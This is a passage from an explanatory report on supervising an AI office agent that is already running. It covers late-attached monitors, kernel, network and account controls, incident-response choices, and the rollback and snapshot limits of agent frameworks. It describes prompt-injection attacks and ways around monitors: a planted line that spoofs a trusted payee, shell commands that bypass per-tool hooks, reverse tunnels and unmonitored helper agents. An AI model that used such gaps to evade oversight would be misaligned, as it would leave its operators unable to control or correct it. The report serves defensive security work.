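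The rules raised false alarms mainly because none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn. The exception "unless someone approved it earlier" therefore never applied, and the rules flagged every risky action they recognised. In the simulated bank, where moving money is the normal job, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. Approvals were also very rare in the two other collections of attacks. None of the three collections had real timestamps, only the order of events, so the rules about 24-hour consent needed specially written logs.

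These monitors saw each run from its first step, but a missing approval looks the same to a monitor whether nobody gave it, nobody recorded it, or the monitor arrived too late to see it. The 29.3% figure is therefore a rough estimate for a late monitor that starts with an empty list of approvals. It is probably too low for the office agent, because a nine-day run contains many more risky actions than a short test task. The small sample also leaves a wide margin of error, from 22% to 38%.

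Agents often get explicit approval when someone is there to give it. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and must get their confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the customer explicitly gave permission before the change. If the monitor makes the agent ask, the office company can expect its list of approvals to grow quickly.

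A little more history can make a rule much more precise. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the recipient has not already appeared in the account data that the agent retrieved. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% on 25 benign banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Over 700 benign banking runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms. A late monitor has no list of known recipients, so it is less precise at first. It can build the list by watching the agent look up accounts, or the company can load the list from its accounting system.

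Taking the list from the agent's old transcripts is riskier. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line to flagged runs that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the account data, and 94% of the flagged payments then passed. In a similar test with email recipients, 99% passed. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made, and none of the planted lines worked. The new rule caught as many attacks as the old one and raised no extra false alarms. An attacker who can tamper with the accounting system itself would still get through.

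### Two working precedents

Network engineers deal with monitors that start late every day. Suricata is open-source software that inspects network traffic for attacks. It can either raise alerts or sit in the path of the traffic and block it. To inspect a session between two computers properly, it follows the exchange from the first packet. After a restart, Suricata may encounter sessions that are already under way.

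Suricata's *Exception Policies* gives administrators a choice of what to do with such sessions. One setting decides whether Suricata picks up sessions midstream at all, and another decides how it treats them. When it is able to block traffic, the main combinations are:

| Midstream pick-up | Treatment | What Suricata does | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Drop (the result of the automatic setting) | Blocks the rest of the session | Stop any run whose start nobody watched |
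| Off | Bypass | Lets the session through without inspecting it | Leave the run unmonitored |
| On | Ignore (the result of the automatic setting) | Tracks, logs and inspects the session from that point | Monitor the run from the joining point |
| On | Pass | Tracks and logs the session, but does not check it for attacks | Record the run without enforcing rules |

The most useful practice to copy is making this decision in advance and writing it down. Suricata refuses to start with certain contradictory settings, such as picking sessions up midstream and also dropping them. It also has an option, off by default, to note in a session's log entry that it applied the midstream policy, so an analyst later knows which verdicts rest on an incomplete view. An agent monitor could mark its verdicts in the same way.

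Dropping sessions is a sensible default for a network because it causes little disruption. A browser that loses its connection usually opens a new one within seconds, and Suricata can inspect the new one from its first packet. An office agent that loses nine days of context, however, may take much longer to get back to work.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a closer precedent, because it concerns AI agents and prompt injection. It lists three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. Within one session, an agent should have at most two. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context window, it should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them.

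Meta's rule is much easier for a late monitor to apply than the office company's rule, because it mostly concerns what the agent *can* do. The company does not have to find out whether the agent opened the personnel folder on day three. The agent can read outside mail, open private folders and send messages, so it needs supervision from step 4,000 onwards. However, the rule also restricts agents that have this access but never used it.

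An agent's history does matter when its permissions change during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems. This switch must be one-way because the agent's context window may still contain an attacker's text. A late monitor that doesn't know whether the switch has happened can turn off outside communication, which is safe in either case.

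A fresh context window returns the office company's automaton to "neither" only if nothing else carries over. If the agent reloads notes it copied from a stranger's email, it reads untrusted content again at the start of the new session. An agent with persistent memory therefore needs a clean restart before the company can treat its session as new.

### Do worst-case rules stop useful work?

The worst-case assumption may leave the agent unable to do its job. For example, an office agent barred from writing to anyone outside the company cannot deal with suppliers. Schneider makes the general point that a stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule it implies, but may ban innocent runs too, and that the strictest rule bans everything. Meta concedes that its own rule fits background processes badly, because asking a person to approve each action there may be disruptive or ineffective.

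Refusing every action that lacks evidence of permission can block much of an agent's legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that does this. In one set of tests, the agents had permission to read data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of those tasks required changes. In the telecom tests, where the tasks did not require changes, the agents did as well as before. A company that starts every permission at "not granted" and leaves it there should expect similar results.

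The damage is much smaller if the agent can obtain what is missing. Sankar and colleagues also tested their monitor on customer-service tasks, with rules that depended partly on earlier events, such as whether the customer had confirmed a change. Without the monitor, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. When the monitor refused calls without explanation, they completed 68.9%. When refusals included the failed rule and a suggested next step, such as asking the customer to confirm, they completed 70.9%, not significantly fewer than without a monitor. The largest model's completion rate fell further, from 77.7% to 71.2%. The monitor in these tests ran from the first step, so a late one would refuse more calls at first, but many of those refusals would concern confirmations that the agent could ask for again.

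The company can also narrow the worst-case rule. Meta suggests that an agent with access to both untrusted content and private data may still write to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. If most of the office agent's outside mail goes to 30 regular suppliers, the manager would only have to check the rest. The company should take the suppliers' addresses from a source that the agent cannot edit, because otherwise an attacker could have added an address during the first nine days.

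OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly recommends requiring a new grant or a stronger approval for sensitive actions, so that an agent's access does not grow unnoticed. It also points out that withholding approval can stop an agent from sending private data, but the agent has already read the data, which may still get out through another permitted route. In the office, that route could be the reference field of a bank payment, which the company's rule on messages does not cover.

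People also get tired of approving requests. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. The office manager will probably read the first few drafts carefully, but may be approving them unread by the fortieth that day. Because "both" never leaves the monitor's list, the requests will continue until the run ends.

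## Where can control be attached to an agent that is already running?

A monitor can block an action only if it sits between the model's output and the action's effect. The office company can put one in the harness, in the operating system, in front of the tools, on the network, or at the services where the agent has accounts. Some controls apply to a program that is already running, but others apply only to programs that start later. An administrator who turns on one of the latter at step 4,000 may wrongly believe that it covers the agent.

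### The harness

A check in the harness gets the most detail, because the harness has the model's input, the name of the tool and every argument of the call. The check can compare a payment's account number with the one in the accounting system and refuse the call before any money moves. Many harnesses offer *hooks*, which run the owner's code at fixed points, such as just before a tool call.

Whether a new hook affects the current run depends on the harness. If the harness reads its settings only at start-up, the company has to restart it for the hook to take effect. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a background service owns each session, so a user can attach to a session partway through, read its history, give it new instructions and leave without interrupting it.

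Hooks on individual tools do not cover everything an agent can do. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still went through as a shell command. Similarly, a hook on the office agent's mail tool would miss a script that sends mail.

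Stopping a task through the harness was also unreliable. The task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process, so the harness could report that it had stopped a task while the process kept running. None of the five widely used agents surveyed had a documented way to suspend a live run, so an overseer has to suspend it from outside the harness.

### Linux controls that have to be there at the start

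Suppose the office agent runs on Linux. Every running program consists of one or more *processes*. To open a file or use the network, a process must send a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A control in the kernel can therefore intercept the mail script as well as the mail tool, but several of the best-known ones don't apply to a process that started before they were put in place.

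The first is the Linux audit system, which records system calls. According to ATO Pathways, a site that lists security settings, each process has a flag for whether the kernel can audit it, and the audit service turns this flag on only for processes that start after it does. Grubb therefore recommends in the service's manual page, *auditd(8)*, adding `audit=1` to the kernel's boot settings, which marks every process as auditable from the beginning. Without this setting, a few processes are impossible to audit properly.

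Jee (2015) reported in *Early processes (daemons) do not report audit events* that services started early in the boot process, including the remote-login service, produced no audit events. Jee's team found this while building its own audit program. If the office company switches on auditing for the first time on day nine, the harness has the same problem. New commands the agent launches should appear in the log, but the files the harness itself opens may not. Adding `audit=1` at that point helps only after a reboot, which ends the run.

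AppArmor confines a program to the files and network access listed in a *profile*. The kernel applies the profile when it executes the program, as Debian's manual page explains, so loading a new profile does not affect an unconfined process that is already running. AppArmor's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells administrators to load the profile and then restart the application.

One good reason for this restriction, given in AppArmor's *Managing profiles*, is that the process may already have opened files or launched programs that the new profile would forbid. Another, from a reply to the Launchpad bug report *AppArmor profile shows not confined* (2020), is that nobody can select the correct profile for a running process without the full execution history since boot. The kernel thus has the same difficulty as a late monitor applying a history-dependent rule. Some early versions of AppArmor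 let administrators confine a running process, on the grounds that imperfect confinement may be better than none, but the project removed the feature.

If the agent already has a profile, an administrator can replace it with a stricter one, and the new version applies from the agent's next access decision. The agent keeps any files it already has open. Removing the old profile before loading the new one leaves the agent unconfined, because the kernel can't attach the new profile to the running process. The status tool can fail to report the unconfined agent if the profile identifies programs by a wildcard.

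A program normally applies two other controls, *seccomp* and *Landlock*, to itself, for instance just before it handles untrusted data. Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make, and Landlock limits its access to files and network ports. Landlock aims to let any process restrict itself securely, even one with no special privileges (Salaün, 2026). It is safe to let an unprivileged program give up its own rights, but not to let it take rights away from other programs.

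The program's future child processes inherit the restrictions. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* notes that the restrictions also survive when a process switches to a different program. But an outside monitor cannot use these calls to restrict the agent. A recent Landlock option covers all the threads of the calling process, but not other processes, and files opened earlier stay accessible. The company may still be able to change the harness so that every new shell command goes through a small launcher, which restricts itself before it runs the command, though commands already running would remain unrestricted.

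### Kernel hooks that do reach a running process

The kernel also checks sensitive operations, such as opening a file or making a connection, at fixed points. An administrator can attach new checks to these points without a reboot by using *eBPF*, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* describes such checks as system-wide, and they can refuse an operation or record it. Because the kernel runs the checks, they also apply to processes that started before the checks were attached.

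Tetragon, an open-source security monitor built on eBPF, also reads `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists running processes, to find those that started before it did. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways to block an operation. The monitor can override a call so that the kernel never performs it, or it can kill the process that made the call. If the process was writing to a file, the data may still end up there after the kill, so the project advises using both methods when the operation must not complete.

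Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a monitor for AI agents, called Argus, on the same hooks. It attaches to an existing agent process, finds that process's descendants in `/proc`, and follows every new child from its first instruction. Argus lets routine operations proceed and judges some of them afterwards. It holds four kinds of operation until it has reached a verdict:

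- sending data over the network
- changing files outside the agent's working folder
- deleting or replacing files that existed before the session
- signalling processes outside the agent's own group

Argus freezes the process mid-call and compares the operation with the user's task. It applies fixed rules first and sends unclear cases to a small language model. If it rejects the operation, it kills only the offending process and its children, so the agent's command fails but the agent can try something else. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

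Attaching took 21 milliseconds on average. Across four models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 54.5% to 25.9%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Argus did well against attacks that ran unfamiliar commands and badly against those that resembled ordinary browsing. With GPT-5.1, 80% of the attacks planted in search results still succeeded. False alarms ranged from none with two of the models to 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2.

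CaMeL, a defence that replaces the way an agent calls tools, stopped slightly fewer attacks on GPT-5.1 (54.8% against 61.1%), and agents using it completed far fewer tasks. It also requires the developer to rebuild the agent, so it can't be added to a run in progress.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on short benchmark tasks, and it would probably do worse if it were attached to the office agent on day nine. Argus accepts text as the user's task only if it observed the user supplying it, so it would have missed the instructions the manager gave on day one. Until somebody repeated them, it would treat sensitive operations as violations. Argus also restricts where a process may send data after that process has read a password file, but it would have no record of a password file the agent read on day three. It might also block the agent from deleting its own old drafts, because they existed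 before Argus was attached. However, Argus checks each transmission as well as each new connection, so it would still check data sent over a connection that had been open since day two.

### Reading the model's traffic

An eBPF program can also copy the text an agent sends to its model provider, by reading it as the agent passes it to its encryption library. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined this text with a record of system calls. In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden command to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, which a second model used to detect that the agent's actions did not fit its task. AgentSight slowed the agent by about 3% on average but cannot block anything.

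This is especially useful to a late monitor because the first request after it joins usually contains the whole context window, which may not be on disk. But some providers store the conversation, so the harness may send only the latest part. Kashyap and colleagues also note that programs written in Go or Rust often have encryption built in, so the usual probe finds nothing.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 agent sessions and found that attack detectors generally did better with system calls and application records together than with either alone. But they ran every session in a fresh container, so each system call was certain to belong to that session. They did not test agents that were already running when the sensor arrived, leaving that to future work, so their results show the value of the evidence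 more than how well a late monitor could use it.

### Workloads in Kubernetes

Many companies run agents in *containers*, isolated environments that share one kernel, and manage them with Kubernetes. Kubernetes can run *admission checks* on each request to create or change a workload, for example to refuse any container with administrator rights. A new check doesn't affect a container that is already running, because the request to create it has already been processed. Similarly, an admission rule that adds a monitoring container beside each new agent won't add one for agents that started before the rule existed.

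The company therefore has to look for existing violations separately. When an administrator tightens the built-in security standard for a group of workloads, Kubernetes checks the running ones against the new standard and warns about violations but does not stop them. Gatekeeper, a widely used policy add-on, can periodically audit existing workloads against its rules. To bring an old agent under the new rules, the company usually has to replace its container, which erases the context window unless the harness has saved it elsewhere.

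### Getting underneath a machine that may be compromised

All the kernel controls depend on a trustworthy kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks the files that agents use, explicitly assumes that the kernel is sound at the start and that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user account. But if the office agent has had administrator rights for nine days without monitoring, an attacker steering it could have loaded kernel code that hides files and processes from every tool on the machine.

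Martignoni, Fattori and colleagues showed how to place a monitor below such a kernel in *Live and Trustworthy Forensic Analysis of Commodity Production Systems* (2010). Their system, HyperSleuth, is a small *hypervisor*, software that runs beneath an operating system and controls its access to the hardware. A hypervisor normally starts before the operating system, but many processors can launch one at any time. HyperSleuth records the processor's state and uses it as the starting state of a virtual machine. The operating system then continues inside the virtual machine from where it left off, and HyperSleuth prevents it from reaching the hypervisor's own memory. The idea came from Blue Pill, malware that took over running computers in this way.

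A compromised machine could pretend to install HyperSleuth and send back invented results. To prevent this, HyperSleuth first establishes a *dynamic root of trust*, a small trusted environment on the suspect machine that an outsider can verify. A trusted computer on the same network sends a challenge, and the suspect machine has to return the correct checksum within a set time. It can do this only if nobody has altered the checksum or launch code and nothing can interrupt them before the hypervisor is in place. Some processors have special instructions that do the same job in hardware.

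Martignoni and colleagues list four guarantees for HyperSleuth. An attacker who controls the operating system cannot tamper with the analysis. Investigators can install HyperSleuth after the compromise, without a reboot. Neither the system nor the attacker can notice it. It can also interrupt its analysis to let the machine run normally.

The researchers tested HyperSleuth on a heavily loaded server that answered internet address queries. The response time rose from about 0.34 to 1.6 milliseconds, with a brief peak of 190 milliseconds at launch. HyperSleuth then copied all 3 gigabytes of memory in about three hours, and no queries timed out. It copied each part of memory before the system could overwrite it, so the result showed the memory as it was when the copying began. On an agent's machine, such a copy would probably include the text of the context window. In another test, HyperSleuth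 detected all seven samples of hidden malware by comparing the operating system's list of processes and other resources with what it found in memory.

HyperSleuth's prototype ran only on 32-bit Windows XP with a single processor core. Its guarantees assume that the attacker does not attack through hardware devices or the processor's system management mode, or use a faster computer to answer the challenge. Malware might detect HyperSleuth by trying to install its own hypervisor. HyperSleuth also can't launch where another hypervisor is already running, as on most rented cloud servers, although the operator of a trusted hypervisor could inspect the machine from there. Neither method can recover memory that the agent overwrote before day nine.

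### The tool gateway and the network

A *tool gateway* is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and passes them on. If the office agent already uses one, a new rule applies from the next call. If it doesn't, somebody has to redirect the harness to one, which may require a restart. A gateway can read the account number in a payment and refuse the call, but it misses anything the agent does by another route. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes the same point about hooks and proxies, and warns that for a session missing from the records, "absence is not a pass". The company can stop the agent from reaching the bank by another route by changing the password and giving the new one only to the gateway.

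A firewall on separate equipment works even if the agent's machine is compromised. It can monitor the destination, timing and volume of traffic, but encryption usually hides the contents. It can block connections to an unknown server, but it can't distinguish a fraudulent payment from a legitimate one at the same bank.

A new firewall rule may also fail to block connections that are already open, because many firewalls accept packets from established connections before checking the other rules. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy cuts existing connections depends on the network plug-in. If the office agent had opened a reverse tunnel on day two, like the one ROME opened at Alibaba, the tunnel could stay usable until somebody closed it.

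### Accounts and credentials

The outermost controls are at the services the agent uses. If the company asks its bank to require a second signature on every new payment, the rule applies to the agent, its helpers and any forgotten script, whichever machine they run on. But the bank can identify only the account, not who is using it. If the agent shares the manager's login, the rule also applies to the manager, and the bank's log won't show which of them made a payment.

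Changing a password may not end the agent's access. After a login, many services issue a *token*, a piece of data that grants access without the password. Some services look up the token at every request, so they can cancel it immediately. Others accept any correctly signed token until it expires, which may take minutes or days. The company should ask each service to end open sessions and revoke tokens, and find out how long any tokens that can't be revoked will keep working.

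### What a newly attached control can miss

Argus follows the descendants of one process on one machine. Kashyap and colleagues say that Argus cannot connect the actions of separate agents that communicate through message queues or shared storage. If the office agent started a helper on a rented server on day four, no control on the office machine will reach that helper, which may have its own copy of a token. The hosting bill may be the easiest way to find the helper.

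Scheduled jobs can escape monitoring even on the same machine. When the Linux job scheduler starts a script, the script is a child process of the scheduler, so a monitor that follows only the agent's descendants will miss it. A system-wide hook can catch the script, but only if its rules apply to more than the agent's own processes.

Instructions may also be waiting to be delivered. In *Prime Agent*, messages between agents stay in a queue until the recipient becomes active, so a helper could receive an order on day ten that the main agent sent on day eight. Requests to outside services are harder to stop. If the agent has already told the bank to pay a supplier on Friday, there is no further step for a control on the agent to block, and only the bank can cancel the payment.

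These are the company's options for the office agent at step 4,000:

| Attachment point | Does it take hold of the current run? | What it sees | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hooks | If the harness rereads its settings; otherwise after a restart | Model input, tool calls and their arguments | Individual tool calls |
| Linux audit | New commands yes; the harness itself perhaps not, if it started before the audit service without `audit=1` | System calls | Nothing |
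| AppArmor | Only if the agent already has a profile | File and network access covered by the profile | The same, except files already open |
| Seccomp and Landlock | Only if the process restricts itself | Little beyond refused operations | System calls; access to files and ports |
| Kernel-wide eBPF hooks | Yes | System calls and, with an added probe, often the model's traffic | File, network and process operations |
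| Hypervisor such as HyperSleuth | Yes, if no other hypervisor is running | Memory, processes, system calls | Nothing, in HyperSleuth's published analyses |
| Kubernetes admission checks | No | Requests to create or change workloads | New or changed workloads |
| Tool gateway | From the next call, if the agent's calls go through it | Tool calls and their arguments | Individual calls on that route |
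| Firewall | New connections yes; open ones depend on the firewall | Destinations, times, volumes | Connections to chosen destinations |
| Mail, bank and cloud accounts | Yes, though some tokens last until they expire | Everything done through the account | Messages, payments and access, wherever the request comes from |

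## Should the agent be left running, paused or stopped, and what must be repaired?

With new limits in place at the bank and the mail server, the office company still has to decide whether to leave the agent running and watch it, pause it, or stop it for good and start a fresh one. It may also have to repair what the agent did during the first nine days.

Security teams make the same choice when they find an intruder in a network, as part of what they call *incident response*. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates the law or the organisation's security policies, or an imminent threat of either. So if the company requires approval for every agent, an unapproved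 one is an incident from the moment it starts, even if it has only paid genuine invoices. An approved agent whose monitor arrived late is not an incident until there are signs of harm.

Nelson and colleagues expect organisations to contain an incident, remove its cause and recover from it. They no longer give detailed instructions, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. The company therefore has to decide for itself when to contain an incident.

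### Watching longer or containing at once

There are good reasons to leave the agent running for a while. Its working memory may hold text that exists nowhere else and would be lost if the program stopped. It may also be halfway through a job. For example, it may have told a supplier that money is on its way but not yet sent it. Watching the agent can also reveal things that no file contains, such as a helper on a rented server that may be detectable only when it next contacts the main agent.

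But the harm may continue in the meantime. Waiting can also destroy evidence, because a running agent edits its notes, compacts its context window and lets old logs expire. An attacker who notices the monitor may hurry or start deleting evidence.

A rough calculation can help, although these numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has compromised the agent, and that a compromised agent costs the company €2,500 an hour. The expected loss from leaving it running is then €500 an hour. If stopping it and starting a fresh one costs €3,000, mostly in lost work, the expected loss from leaving it running reaches that amount after six hours.

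Six hours is slightly too long, because the company may watch the agent and then have to stop it anyway. If the investigation always gives the right answer, the company still has a 20% chance of paying the €3,000 at the end, which adds €600 to the expected cost of watching. The break-even point therefore falls to 4.8 hours.

Pausing changes the result much more. Suppose a pause prevents all further harm but costs €200 in broken connections and interrupted jobs, plus €100 an hour in late work. The same €600 applies, since the company may still have to stop the agent afterwards.

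| Length of investigation | Leave running | Pause | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | €725 | €825 | €3,000 |
| 4 hours | €2,600 | €1,200 | €3,000 |
| 8 hours | €4,600 | €1,600 | €3,000 |
| 30 hours | €15,600 | €3,800 | €3,000 |

Leaving the agent running is cheapest if the check takes less than half an hour. Pausing is cheapest for checks that take between half an hour and 22 hours, and stopping is cheapest for longer ones.

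These results depend heavily on the 20%. If the chance of compromise is only 2%, the expected loss from running falls to €50 an hour, and a pause costs more than it saves. Expected cost also leaves out whether the company could survive the loss. A 1% chance of losing €50,000 in the next hour has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €500, but a small company that could not survive the larger loss should contain the agent sooner. Waiting is worthwhile only if the investigation could change the decision. If the relevant logs cannot be recovered, the company is paying to wait without learning anything.

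The company can also keep the agent running with fewer powers. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five levels of risk: reading, writing, running code, using the network, and destructive actions. When the system confirms an attack, it restores the latest snapshot and removes the riskiest level the agent still has. After a set number of safe actions in a row, for example five, it restores one level. At the lowest setting, the office agent could still read invoices and flag odd ones, but not pay them.

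The whole system, which also filters inputs and checks tool calls, cut unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% of tasks in simulated tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 in the simplest harness. A monitor that arrives late should be much slower to give powers back, because five safe actions are no evidence that an agent isn't waiting for a trigger.

### Pausing agents that are talking to each other

A pause can fail even when the harness reports that it worked. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets out tests for this in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. In one test, the agent proposes two actions in the same step and only one needs approval. The framework fails if the other action runs during the supposed pause, because a person who then says no is too late to prevent it. In another test, a step acts before it asks for approval. The framework fails if it restarts the whole step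 after approval and so repeats the action. One widely used framework asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step to bypass, but it still failed the cancellation and timeout tests.

Pausing an agent is harder when it has helpers. Suppose the office agent (A) has a helper (B) that also pays invoices, and they share a budget of €1,000. A may spend €600 and B €400, and either can transfer some of its share to the other by message. The company wants to copy both agents so it can examine them and perhaps restart them later.

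If the company copies A, and A then sends €100 to B before the company copies B, the copies add up to €1,100 because they show B holding money that A has not yet sent. If the company restarts both agents from these copies, the agents can overspend. If the company copies B first and A sends the €100 before the company copies A, the copies add up to only €900 because neither includes the €100.

K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). It uses a special message called a *marker*, and works like this:

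1. One program records its own state, sends a marker to every program it can send messages to, and only then sends anything else. It also starts recording the messages that arrive.
2. When another program receives its first marker, it records its own state, notes that nothing was in transit from the sender of that marker, and sends out markers of its own. It starts recording arrivals from everyone else.
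3. When a program that has already recorded its state receives a marker, it stops recording messages from that sender. The ones it has recorded from that sender were in transit at the time of the snapshot.

The snapshot is complete once every program has received a marker from everyone who can send to it. With the two agents, it could go as follows:

| Event | A has | B has | What goes into the snapshot |
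|---|---|---|---|
| B sends €50 to A | €600 | €350 | Nothing yet |
| A starts the snapshot and sends B a marker | €600 | €350 | A: €600 |
| A sends €100 to B | €500 | €350 | Nothing |
| B's €50 reaches A | €550 | €350 | In transit to A: €50 |
| A's marker reaches B, and B sends one back | €550 | €350 | B: €350; in transit to B: nothing |
| A's €100 reaches B | €550 | €450 | Nothing |
| B's marker reaches A | €550 | €450 | A stops recording |

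The snapshot contains €600, €350 and €50 in transit, which adds up to €1,000. The later payment of €100 is missing from both sides, so the copies are consistent. In larger systems the recorded state may never have existed, but it is always one that the system could have passed through.

The algorithm assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost. It also needs every program to handle markers. The harness code would do this for the agent, not the language model, but banks and mail servers will not handle them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) builds on Chandy and Lamport's work to describe how agents return to an earlier state. It puts payment systems and mailboxes in an "outside world" that restoring an agent does not generally restore. Its checkpoints also leave out messages in transit.

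On day nine, the office company will probably find that its harness has no markers. The company can instead make the tool gateway hold new calls, wait for the outstanding ones to finish, and then freeze and copy both agents. If both run on one virtual machine, it can freeze the whole machine. It should also ask the bank for a list of pending payments, since those are in transit too.

### In what order to act

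For an agent that is not visibly doing damage, a sensible order would be:

1. **Limit the credentials.** The bank can hold every new payment for approval. Holding payments is better than making them fail, because an agent that gets errors may retry until its context window fills up and the harness compacts it.
2. **Suspend the schedules.** Someone copies the list of scheduled jobs and queued messages, then switches them off so that nothing new starts during the copying.
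3. **Take a snapshot.** It should cover memory, files and helpers, with the shortest-lived evidence first.
4. **Pause the agent.** The company should do this from outside the harness and then check with the bank and mail server that nothing is still going out.
5. **Examine the copies.** Investigators work on a machine with no network connection, so that a copy of the agent cannot send anything.

The snapshot comes before the pause because connections can time out while the agent is frozen. Some systems have to do both together. E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines, must pause the machine before copying it, which adds more than four seconds.

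If the agent is still sending out personnel files, the company should cut its network connection first, even though this may lose some evidence. The snapshot also needs protection. Crabbox, a tool that saves copies of development machines, warns that they may contain passwords. One kind of copy can't be deleted by hand and lasts for at least 30 days, so the company would have to change any passwords in that copy.

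### AIR: an agent that responds to its own incidents

A person may take hours to respond. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automated the response with what they describe as the first incident-response system for language-model agents. It runs inside the harness and follows plain-language rules, each with three parts. The *trigger* names a tool, and the system considers the rule only after the agent uses that tool. The *check* describes a harmful situation, such as a sensitive file having been copied into an unprotected folder. The *remedy* describes the fix, which here is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed.

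The agent itself decides whether the check applies, using its recent context and its inspection tools. If the check applies, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans before they lead to a tool call.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent, and judged the results by hand. Adding up their figures by category gives these totals:

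| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | All 122 in the categories where repair was possible |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 of those tasks for other reasons. Checking took about 7 to 12 seconds, and repair took about 10 to 26 seconds. Safe tasks took at least 40% longer with AIR than without it.

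Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable for 18 of the 25 categories of code incident because the harm was irreversible. For example, a file that has been posted online can't be made private again. In those cases, AIR could only try to prevent a repetition. When the researchers had a model write the rules, it sometimes proposed repairs the agent had no means of carrying out, such as restoring a deleted file.

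AIR would suit a late monitor less well. It checks for damage just after each step, when the relevant text is still in the context window. A check that inspects a whole folder might find a file the agent copied there on day three, but only if a later tool call triggers the rule. AIR also relies on the agent to judge and repair its own actions, which makes little sense if the company suspects that an attacker is steering it. The repair may also destroy evidence, since deleting the copied file deletes its time stamp. The company could still use such rules, but a separate program or a fresh agent should carry them out, after the snapshot.

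### What rewinding leaves behind

Many harnesses let a user rewind the conversation to an earlier point. This removes text from the context window but doesn't undo sent mail or completed payments, and it often doesn't restore changed files. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed each agent once during command-line tasks and then tried to recover it. When they restored only the conversation, 8% to 13% of the recoveries were correct. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%. The rest failed because the agent depended on things outside both the conversation and the files, such as programs running in the background.

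Their own system, Crab, recovered every task. It watches the operating system through eBPF and decides after each step whether to save the files, the running programs, both or neither. Because more than three-quarters of steps changed nothing that a recovery would need, Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Saving everything after every step made the work take up to 3.78 times as long on a crowded machine. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes an even faster method, which saves a sandbox in about 14 milliseconds and restores it in 5. These systems make frequent snapshots practical, but a company that installs one on day nine will have no snapshot from day two.

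The opposite mistake is to restore the machine but not the agent's context. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that restores local files and remote databases together but does not rewind the context, so that the agent remembers which attempts failed. This is useful when an agent is trying out solutions, but if the context contains a fraudster's email, the agent may make the same payment again.

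Even deleting the text may not be enough. The server that runs a model can store intermediate results from text the model has read in a *key-value cache*, so that it does not have to process the same text again at the next step. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests what happens if an application deletes part of a conversation while the server keeps the cache.

The researchers' agent had to send a confidential document to the finance desk. An earlier part of the conversation named a different recipient, but the application had rejected and removed that part. They then gave the model the same remaining text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation. They tested 63 cases, covering seven families of open models, three ways of introducing the wrong recipient and three strengths of wording.

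With the old cache, the models sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases, although the request never mentioned that name. This never happened with a rebuilt cache or a full restart. A neutral mention of the recipient, without any command, was enough to cause the error in 7 of 21 cases. Two of the models failed every time and three never did. The rollback function of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, did not solve the problem because it restored the conversation correctly but left the cache unchanged.

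This happens only if the application keeps a particular session's cache. Some servers reuse a cache only for text that is in the new request, which avoids the problem. Zhang and Yang could not tell what commercial providers do internally. The office company can easily protect itself by opening a new session with the model.

According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the harness must also remove abandoned steps from the saved session history, or mark them so that it cannot load them again. It must then undo anything those steps wrote to persistent memory.

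### Approvals that count twice, or not at all

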